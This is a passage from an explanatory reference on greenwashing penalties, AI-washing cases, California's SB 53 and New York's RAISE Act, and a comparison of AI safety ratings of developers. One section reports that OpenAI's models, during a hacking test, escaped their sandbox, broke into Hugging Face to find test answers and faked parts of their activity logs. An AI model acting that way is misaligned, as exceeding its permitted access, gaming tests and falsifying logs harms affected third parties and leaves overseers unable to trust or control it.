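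Rewards can also corrupt the measurements. China judged city officials partly on air quality, which the cities measured themselves. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) studied the switch to automatic monitors that officials could not easily manipulate. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Many of the earlier readings had evidently been too low, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

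### How long the money lasted

ESG and environmental funds attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Republican politicians had attacked ESG investing, and the American securities regulator had moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules. But one investor said that European investors were still asking companies about emissions.

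Companies seem to have noticed that investors no longer push them to act on emissions. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public without having disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions, whereas Lyft had committed to carbon neutrality before its own listing in 2019. Both AI developers were preparing to report under a Californian law, so the legal duty was still having an effect.

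A reward that depends on what investors currently favour is a particularly weak reason to start a long project. Bams and van der Kroft find that the benefits of investor pressure take years to appear, partly because companies wait for old equipment to wear out before replacing it. A company that started replacing equipment in 2021 to please ESG funds would have seen investors withdrawing money from those funds in 2025, perhaps before the new equipment was running. Government schemes can lapse too. Indonesia suspended PROPER during the economic crisis of 1998 and revived it only in 2002.

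## How have regulators punished greenwashing and false claims about AI?

Regulators have fined investment firms millions of dollars for greenwashing, nearly always because a firm did not do what it had promised its customers. They have rarely asked how much pollution the firm financed. American agencies have used the same approach against companies that exaggerated their use of AI. California now applies it to AI safety, and New York will from January 2027. Complaints about developers' safety claims have not yet led to any announced penalty.

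### A gap between words and conduct

Suppose two funds each invest 2% of their money in coal mining companies. The first promises its customers that it holds no coal, and the second makes no promise. Both finance coal to the same extent, but only the first has misled anyone. It can correct this by selling the coal shares or by deleting the promise.

Most greenwashing cases rest on general laws against misleading investors or consumers, which don't set any standard for environmental conduct. An official at the SEC, the American securities regulator, summed up the principle in a statement quoted by JD Supra: investment advisers "must ensure that their actions conform to their words".

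A company can also mislead people by leaving something out. Keurig, which sells coffee pods, told investors that its tests with recycling plants had confirmed that the pods could be recycled. It did not mention that two of America's largest recycling companies had serious doubts and did not plan to accept the pods. Keurig paid the SEC $1.5 million in September 2024. An AI developer would do something similar if it announced that outside experts had tested its model but left out their main concern.

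### DWS, from whistleblower to fines

DWS is a German asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. Its annual report for 2020 described €459 billion of the roughly €790 billion it managed as "ESG integrated". That term can mean merely that an analyst looked at ESG information before buying a share, whatever the information showed.

DWS had dismissed its head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, in March 2021, just before publishing the report, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS $19 Million Following Greenwashing Investigation*. That August, she alleged that the report misrepresented how widely DWS used ESG integration. DWS rejected the allegation, but its shares fell by more than 13% in a day. In its next annual report, DWS used a stricter definition of ESG assets and counted only about €115 billion.

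In May 2022, about 50 officials searched the offices of Deutsche Bank and DWS (Hetzner, 2022). Prosecutors said they had found signs that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of its investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses (quoted in IPE, an investment magazine). DWS's chief executive resigned the day after the search.

The American case ended first, in September 2023, when a DWS subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million over its ESG claims. The SEC found that DWS had advertised a policy for considering ESG factors that its investment staff had not properly followed. The $25 million in the title of the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes the penalty from a separate case about money laundering controls.

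The German case against DWS ended in April 2025 with a €25 million fine. The fine covered statements made between mid-2020 and January 2023, according to ESG Post's *German asset manager DWS fined €25 million for greenwashing claims*. DWS had called itself a "leader" in ESG and said that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA", and prosecutors concluded that these claims did not match reality. AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

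Neither penalty depended on whether DWS's funds had helped or harmed the environment. The cases also began with an insider. Outsiders could read DWS's ESG policy but not see whether its fund managers followed it.

### Other cases against fund managers

The other leading cases follow the same pattern. The SEC imposed the first four penalties below, and Australia's Federal Court imposed the last three in cases brought by the country's securities regulator.

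| Firm | Date | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon Investment Adviser | May 2022 | Implied that all investments in certain funds had been through an ESG quality review, when some had not | $1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | November 2022 | Filled in many ESG questionnaires after choosing the investments, although its policy was to do so before | $4 million |
| WisdomTree | October 2024 | Said three funds excluded fossil fuels and tobacco, but they held companies involved in coal mining, gas and tobacco sales | $4 million |
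| Invesco | November 2024 | Said 70–94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", but counted index funds that ignored ESG | $17.5 million |
| Mercer Super | August 2024 | Said "Sustainable Plus" options excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels, but they held companies in all three | A$11.3 million |
| Vanguard Investments Australia | September 2024 | Said it screened a bond fund on ethical grounds, but had not screened about 74% of it by value | A$12.9 million |
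| Active Super | March 2025 | Said it had ruled out gambling, coal mining and Russian investments, among others, but held some of each | A$10.5 million |

Goldman's case had the least to do with environmental harm. The SEC claimed only that staff had done the research in the wrong order, not that Goldman had picked dirtier companies than it should have. An investor might reasonably care about the order, since a questionnaire completed after a purchase can't have influenced the decision to buy.

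Part of WisdomTree's problem was that data from outside suppliers did not identify all the companies the firm had promised to exclude. The firm was still responsible for keeping that promise. A fund manager can therefore be liable for what its ESG rater misses.

Active Super argued that it held many of the disputed companies only indirectly, through pooled funds, and that its customers would understand the difference. The court rejected this argument because an ordinary reader of Active Super's website would not have distinguished between direct and indirect holdings.

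### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

Most of these penalties were small for the firms that paid them. DWS earned about €2.5 billion in management fees in 2024, so the German fine equaled less than four days of fees. Invesco's parent had revenue of about $6.1 billion that year, so the $17.5 million penalty equaled roughly one day of revenue.

The Australian penalties were larger relative to the products involved. Vanguard's bond fund held about A$1 billion and charged about 0.26% a year, so the penalty came to roughly five years of the fund's fees.

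A fine deters greenwashing only if the firm expects to lose more from the fine than it earns from the claim. Hartzmark and Sussman found that Morningstar's top sustainability grade brought funds about 4% more money. Suppose an exaggerated claim brought the same 4%, or $2 billion, to a firm with $50 billion in ESG funds. At a fee of 0.5% a year, the firm would earn an extra $10 million a year, or $30 million over three years. A $4 million fine would not outweigh that even if the firm were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $300 million.

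Bad publicity can cost a company more than the fine. The one-day fall in DWS's shares cut its market value by about €1 billion, more than twenty times the two ESG penalties combined. But investors may have been reacting to the fear that DWS would lose clients as well as to the allegation, and most of the cases in the table attracted much less attention.

There is some evidence that companies have become more careful about what they say. RepRisk, a data firm that tracks reports of corporate misconduct, counted 12% fewer greenwashing cases in the year to June 2024, the first fall in six years. But severe cases rose by about 30%, and the overall fall doesn't show whether companies behaved better or made fewer claims.

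Some companies now say little about their environmental goals, a practice called "greenhushing". South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. Silence is better than a false claim, but it makes it harder for investors to recognise the companies that are doing well. Fear of fines may be one reason for the silence, but American companies have also faced political attacks for supporting ESG.

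### Rules on claims and fund names

Some regulators have written rules specifically for green claims rather than relying only on general bans. Since 31 May 2024, every firm authorised by the UK's FCA has had to ensure that its sustainability claims match the product and are "fair, clear and not misleading". The FCA's guidance adds that firms should be able to support their claims with evidence and not leave out important information. Since April 2025, a separate law has allowed the UK's competition authority to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

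The EU has gone further by setting minimum investment standards for funds that use ESG terms in their names. ESMA's guidelines have applied to new funds since November 2024 and to existing ones since May 2025. A fund with an ESG term in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its environmental or social aims. If the name includes a word such as "sustainable", the fund must also exclude certain companies, including those that earn 1% or more of their revenue from coal or 10% or more from oil.

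A fund that didn't qualify for its name could sell the shares that disqualified it or change the name. ESMA later examined nearly 1,000 notices that large fund managers had sent to their investors. About two-thirds of the funds had changed their names, often by dropping an ESG term, and more than half had changed their investment policies. The labels therefore became more accurate, and some funds seem to have changed how they invest, though a fund that only drops "sustainable" from its name can keep all its shares.

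Regulators have abandoned or cut back other plans. The SEC disbanded its climate and ESG enforcement group in 2024. In 2025 it stopped defending its climate disclosure rules in court and withdrew a proposal on how funds should describe their ESG practices. In the EU, a proposed law requiring independent checks of companies' green claims before publication stalled in June 2025. The EU then agreed to exempt most companies from its sustainability reporting rules, keeping them only for companies with more than about 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The exempt companies will publish fewer figures, so their claims will be harder to check.

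Since September 2026, however, another EU law has banned general claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show excellent environmental performance. A company that makes a promise about its future environmental performance must also publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert regularly check its progress.

### False claims about using AI

Companies can also exaggerate their use of AI, which is known as AI-washing. The SEC announced its first two cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said it used AI to turn its clients' data into better investment decisions, but it had no such system. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", among other claims it could not support.

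Regulators took the same approach in later cases. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system and claimed it removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors but imposed no fine. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, took action against Workado for claiming that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. A test on general text found that the tool was 53% accurate, little better than chance.

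These cases concern claims about what a product can do, not whether it is safe. Such claims are relatively easy to check, because someone can run the product or find out whether people are doing its work. A claim that a model poses little risk of catastrophe is much harder to test.

A mining case is a closer precedent for false safety claims. In January 2019, a dam at a Vale mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued only after the collapse, alleging that Vale had obtained stability certificates dishonestly and then told investors, including in its sustainability reports, that its dams were safe. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, less than a hundredth of the about $7 billion it had already agreed to pay in Brazil for the damage.

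### False safety claims in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework. They also violate the law if they break the framework, even if they say nothing false about it.

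A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, which are likely when experts disagree about the risks. But it could also make cases hard to win, since a developer may be able to cite a test or an expert opinion that supported its view.

New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on California's law. The comparison below uses the Act's final wording, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

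| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| False safety statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | The same |
| Breaking one's own framework | A violation for large developers | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Contents of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
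| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |

The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's Act bans smaller developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but provides no penalty if they do. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers.

The smallest company that counts as large has $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of that, or less than one day's revenue. The UK's limit of 10% of turnover would allow a $50 million fine for the same company. California's law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a developer that repeatedly violated its own framework might owe several million dollars.

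New York and California both initially proposed higher maximum penalties. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A committee analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum and no good-faith exception. Illinois has since passed its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

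Neither state routinely checks whether developers keep their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, says that enforcement in California will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The DWS case began in roughly this way. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report violations, a protection that might have helped someone in Fixler's position.

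### The first complaints and investigations

The first public complaint under SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Once a model reached that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

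OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this wording in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

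In a more serious incident, which came to light in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from hacking, and they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes some behaviour during safety tests.

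A state official confirmed at a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is arguable, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and SB 53 covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law exempts tests designed to bring out that deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. At the same hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

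California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, the state could ask whether the company had followed its own framework. Alabama had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

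The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June under ordinary consumer law, accuses OpenAI and its chief executive of deceiving the public by marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable. It cites advertisements telling parents that the product is safe for teenagers, and alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. These claims concern harm to users more than catastrophic risk, and no court has ruled on them. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

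### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose Developer A's framework says that it will not release a model that scores above 60% on a biological weapons test until it has added certain safeguards. Developer B's framework says that it will take "appropriate measures" if the risk becomes serious. Each builds a model that scores 62% and releases it without those safeguards. Developer A has clearly broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while Developer B, which took the same risk, can argue that its measures were appropriate.

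Developer A can also avoid the problem by weakening its promise before the release. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The public would learn about the change, but possibly only after the model was released.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that its framework was ambiguous if the text had plainly required the safeguards for every model with a high cybersecurity risk. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep their commitments vague, and the same incentive applies to their other public statements. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, just as some companies already avoid talking about their climate targets.

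Vague wording does not always protect a company, however. German prosecutors fined DWS over vague slogans about leadership and DNA, and Florida is making a similar argument about the word "safe". But American courts often dismiss general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on, so a vague safety claim is probably less risky in the United States than in Germany. Both cases also concern claims about the present, and a promise to take "appropriate measures" in the future is harder to prove false.

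The incentive to write vague frameworks is probably weak while the maximum penalty is $1 million, because a large developer may care more about looking serious to customers and its own staff. Higher penalties would strengthen that incentive, so raising fines without also requiring more precise frameworks could make the frameworks less informative.

New York partly settles how specific developers must be by requiring them to describe their practices "in detail", and its regulator can write more specific rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists how much detail California should demand among its open questions. The EU's new rule on environmental promises is stricter than either state's approach because it bars companies from advertising future improvements without measurable targets.

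Lawmakers could also set the safety standard themselves, so that developers would gain nothing by promising less. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that failed certain safety tests, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). The governor vetoed it in 2024. Since the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In early December 2026, California's Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill intended to slow AI development and better manage its risks (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

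## Who rates AI developers on safety, and do the ratings agree?

Non-profits, university researchers and one independent writer have produced the main safety ratings of AI developers. All four ratings compared here put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but they rank those four companies differently. The ratings also have very few companies in common, so it is hard to tell how much they agree.

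### What each rater looks at

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the four. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a developer's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence comes from company documents, news reports and standard safety tests of the models. The Institute also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded.

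Some indicators reflect the Institute's own views about what a responsible company should do. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer that tests its models carefully but opposes the ban gets no credit on that item. The 2026 edition also added an indicator on military use.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates companies only on their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had published. It later narrowed the evidence, partly because big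 companies publish more and partly because a research paper may describe a single experiment rather than a lasting commitment.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how open 13 companies are about their main AI models by counting how many of 100 pieces of information each one discloses. Many of these have little to do with safety, such as how much water the company used to train the model. Only ten come under the headings of risks and mitigations, though some others, such as those on reporting incidents, also relate to safety.

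AI Lab Watch was a website where one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on what they were doing about extreme risks. One category was how well a company had prepared for models that pretend to be safe while working against their developer. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The University of California, Berkeley, published a similar assessment in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with recommended practices for managing risk and found that the companies followed them to varying degrees.

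### From evidence to a score

The Future of Life Institute's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts grade it. Each expert grades companies in the areas they know, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The Institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six area grades. Within an area, each expert decides how much each indicator matters, so two experts could agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades.

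SaferAI scores each criterion from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 10% if it barely mentions the subject and 50% if it covers it moderately well. It scores lower if it says the company "may consider" a step than if it says the company will take it. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others reviewed the scores. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

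The Transparency Index gives one point for each item disclosed. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Companies averaged about 31 points at that stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The scorers' agreement was about three-quarters of the way from that level to perfect agreement, which is still good.

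Each company then saw its score and could respond. The average score rose by 9.71 points as a result, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of these gains came from correcting the team's mistakes and some from companies disclosing more.

AI Lab Watch relied on the judgement of one person, Stein-Perlman, who described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". The site's announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, added, "I don't feel great about the numbers".

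None of these raters sells ratings to the companies it covers, but raters can have other ties to those companies. SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, and then ranked G42 third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help, and the good score may simply mean that SaferAI gave good advice. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had settled the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

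### The scores

The table shows the 11 developers that are in the latest AI Safety Index or in at least two of the other ratings. A dash means the rater did not cover the company.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 46 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 35 | 17% |
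| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 41 | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 31 | 5% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | – | 26 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 14 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – | 32 | 1% |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | – | 18 | – |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | – | 3% |

Only five companies appear in all four columns. IBM got the best transparency score, 95, in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but none of the other three raters covered it, so it is not in the table.

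The percentages depend heavily on the standard each rater chose. SaferAI chose a deliberately demanding standard, under which a company that matched the best of its peers on each of the 65 criteria would still get only 51%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, used an easier standard in an early scoring of safety policies and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. Comparing the raters' rankings of the companies is therefore more useful than comparing their scores.

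The ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI scored Anthropic on a framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its rankings in July 2026, so SaferAI's current scores may differ from those in the paper. The Transparency Index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3.

Even a single rater's scores can change a lot between editions. DeepSeek got 0.37 in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 that winter and 0.47 the next summer. Anthropic stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 throughout. DeepSeek's conduct may have changed, but the index also went from 33 indicators to 35 and then 37, and from six reviewers to eight and then seven. Readers can't tell from the published grades how much of the movement came from DeepSeek's conduct and how much from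 changes to the index.

### Do they put companies in the same order?

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlations below are this reference's own calculations. They use the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), because it is closer in date to the other ratings than the 2026 edition is. It has five companies in common with SaferAI:

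| Developer | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | Rank | SaferAI | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 16% | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The same method gives these results for all the pairs:

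| Ratings compared | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 7 | 0.71 |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.89 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 |
| Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.83 |

Most of these correlations are well above the average of 0.54 between ESG ratings. They are weak evidence that AI safety raters agree more than ESG raters do, because they are based on only five to seven companies, while the ESG figure is based on 924.

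With only five companies, a rater ranking them at random would have had about a 12% chance (14 of the 120 possible orders) of reaching a correlation of 0.70 or more with the other rater. The correlation is also very sensitive to small differences in scores. In the winter index, xAI was ahead of Meta by 0.07 points on a 4.3-point scale, and swapping them would have raised the correlation to 0.90. Meta overtook xAI in the summer 2026 edition, and the correlation using those scores is 0.90.

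The 0.71 correlation between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index is less likely to be due to luck, because random rankings of seven companies would agree that closely only about 4% of the time. Both indexes put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three, but they may agree on little else.

Suppose that two raters agreed on those three leaders, but then drew lots to decide the order within the top three and within the bottom four. The squared differences would add up to 4 on average for the top three and 10 for the bottom four. The correlation would then average

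1 − 6 × 14 / (7 × 48) = 0.75

The actual figure is slightly lower, so the two ratings agree about as well as they would if they agreed only on which three developers lead. Likewise, if the AI Safety Index and SaferAI agreed only that Anthropic and OpenAI were the top two of the five, their correlation would also average 0.75, compared with the actual 0.70.

That may be enough for someone choosing between Anthropic and xAI, but it is little help to a government deciding whether to award a contract to Meta or xAI.

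### Why agreement may mislead

The raters are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that their ratings are right. In its area on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. In its area on existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of each company's safety research and adds newer work. These two areas make up a third of the institute's overall score.

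Sharing evidence saves a lot of work, and SaferAI's evidence is detailed. But if SaferAI misreads a framework or overlooks a passage, the mistake can affect both ratings, which would then agree with each other but be wrong.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each rater's score is the company's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error have equal variance across companies. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, their scores will have a correlation of 0.5. If half the variance in each rater's error comes from a shared source, the correlation rises to 0.75, even though neither rater is more accurate.

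Raters can also share an opinion of a developer. Most people who work on AI safety have a view of which developers take it seriously, and that view could influence their grades on separate topics, as it seems to at ESG raters. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas of the 2026 index, and OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment. Anthropic may deserve its grades, or some reviewers may think well of the company and grade it generously in every area.

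The reviewers' individual grades would help settle this, but the Institute keeps them confidential. Confidentiality may let reviewers be franker about companies they deal with in their own work, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how much the reviewers agree. The same average can come from consensus or from sharp disagreement. A company would average 2.0 if all seven reviewers gave it a C, or if three gave it an A, three gave it an F and one gave it a C.

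The other raters are easier to check. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores. The Transparency Index publishes the information behind each company's score and how often its scorers agreed.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues note that they give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% (Google DeepMind had 21% in the July version used above). They think the ratings complement each other because they measure different things. This is partly right, but scope, measurement and weights all seem to contribute to the disagreement.

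Scope is probably the most important reason the ratings disagree. SaferAI considers only what a framework commits the company to. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen and has more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also gave credit for what companies had done. In its July scores, Google DeepMind was 16.4 points ahead of Meta before rounding. Testing models for dangerous capabilities accounted for 7.6 of those points, and doing and supporting safety research accounted for 3.9. SaferAI deliberately leaves out this work, which made up about 70% of the gap.

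Scope also explains why Google is ahead of OpenAI in the Transparency Index. OpenAI got at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, including the data and computing power it used. On the ten items about risks and mitigations, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI 7 points, the same as Anthropic, and Google only 3. An investor who cared only about those ten items would rank OpenAI above Google.

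Differences in scope can't explain all of the disagreement. In the winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. They gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, while SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The reviewers must have judged the frameworks differently from SaferAI or given more weight to different parts of them. They choose their own weights and don't publish them, so the effects of measurement and weighting can't be separated. By summer 2026, both companies had updated their frameworks and the institute's grades were much closer, at C for Google DeepMind and C− for Meta.

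It can also be hard to tell whether ratings disagree because they measure the same thing differently or because they cover different things. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch rated xAI above Google DeepMind for sharing information about risks, with scores of 28% and 13%. The same month, the Future of Life Institute rated xAI below Google DeepMind for information sharing, with grades of C+ and B. The Institute's category also covered matters such as whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models, while AI Lab Watch's was about incidents, risks and capabilities.

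When two developers score closely, the weights can decide which ranks higher. SaferAI's four group scores are 23, 27, 20 and 15 for Meta and 22, 21, 27 and 11 for Google DeepMind. SaferAI weights the groups equally, so Meta leads by 21.25 to 20.25. If it counted the third group, the treatment of risks, twice, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6 to 21.0. Meta's lead therefore depends on SaferAI's view that preventing harm from known risks matters no more than identifying or analysing them, which is reasonable but not the only possible view.

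Companies with larger gaps between their scores keep their order when the weights change. AI Lab Watch gave its seven categories weights from 6% to 27%. Equal weights would have left the companies in the same order, except that Meta and xAI would have tied. This fits the ESG evidence, where weights caused little of the disagreement between raters.

### An ESG rater enters the field

ESG raters have begun to cover AI developers too. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Expanding ESG Transparency in Private Markets* (2026) extends the firm's ratings of corporate controversies to a group of large private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The ratings go up to Category 5, for severe incidents. As of May 2026, no controversy at these companies had been rated above Category 2, although OpenAI had dozens of recorded incidents. Meta, which is publicly listed and has faced years of lawsuits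 over harm to users, was rated Category 4 for its impact and Category 3 for the risk to its own finances.

One reason for the low ratings is that Sustainalytics compares the likely cost of an incident with the company's market value. It valued OpenAI at about $842 billion and Mistral at about $12 billion, so a lawsuit that cost $1 billion would take about 0.1% of OpenAI's value but 8% of Mistral's. The harm to the victims could be the same, but OpenAI's investors would face far less financial risk. Sustainalytics assesses impact separately, so this doesn't explain every low rating.

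Later in 2026, Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) compared Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepared to go public. It uses six dimensions, including risk and safety, transparency and environmental stewardship, and is meant to help investors notice problems before they affect revenue. Its two main examples are the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Fable 5, which the American government forced off the market within days of its launch in June, citing national security. Such a suspension costs Anthropic's investors money whether or not the model was dangerous, so it would count against the company in a rating of investor risk even if it protected the public.

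## Do AI safety ratings measure what developers do or what they publish?

Today's AI safety ratings depend mostly on what developers publish. About half of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators give companies credit for revealing information or making a promise, and only six record results. SaferAI scores only written commitments. Safety benchmarks test the models themselves, but many mainly measure how capable a model is, and their results often conflict.

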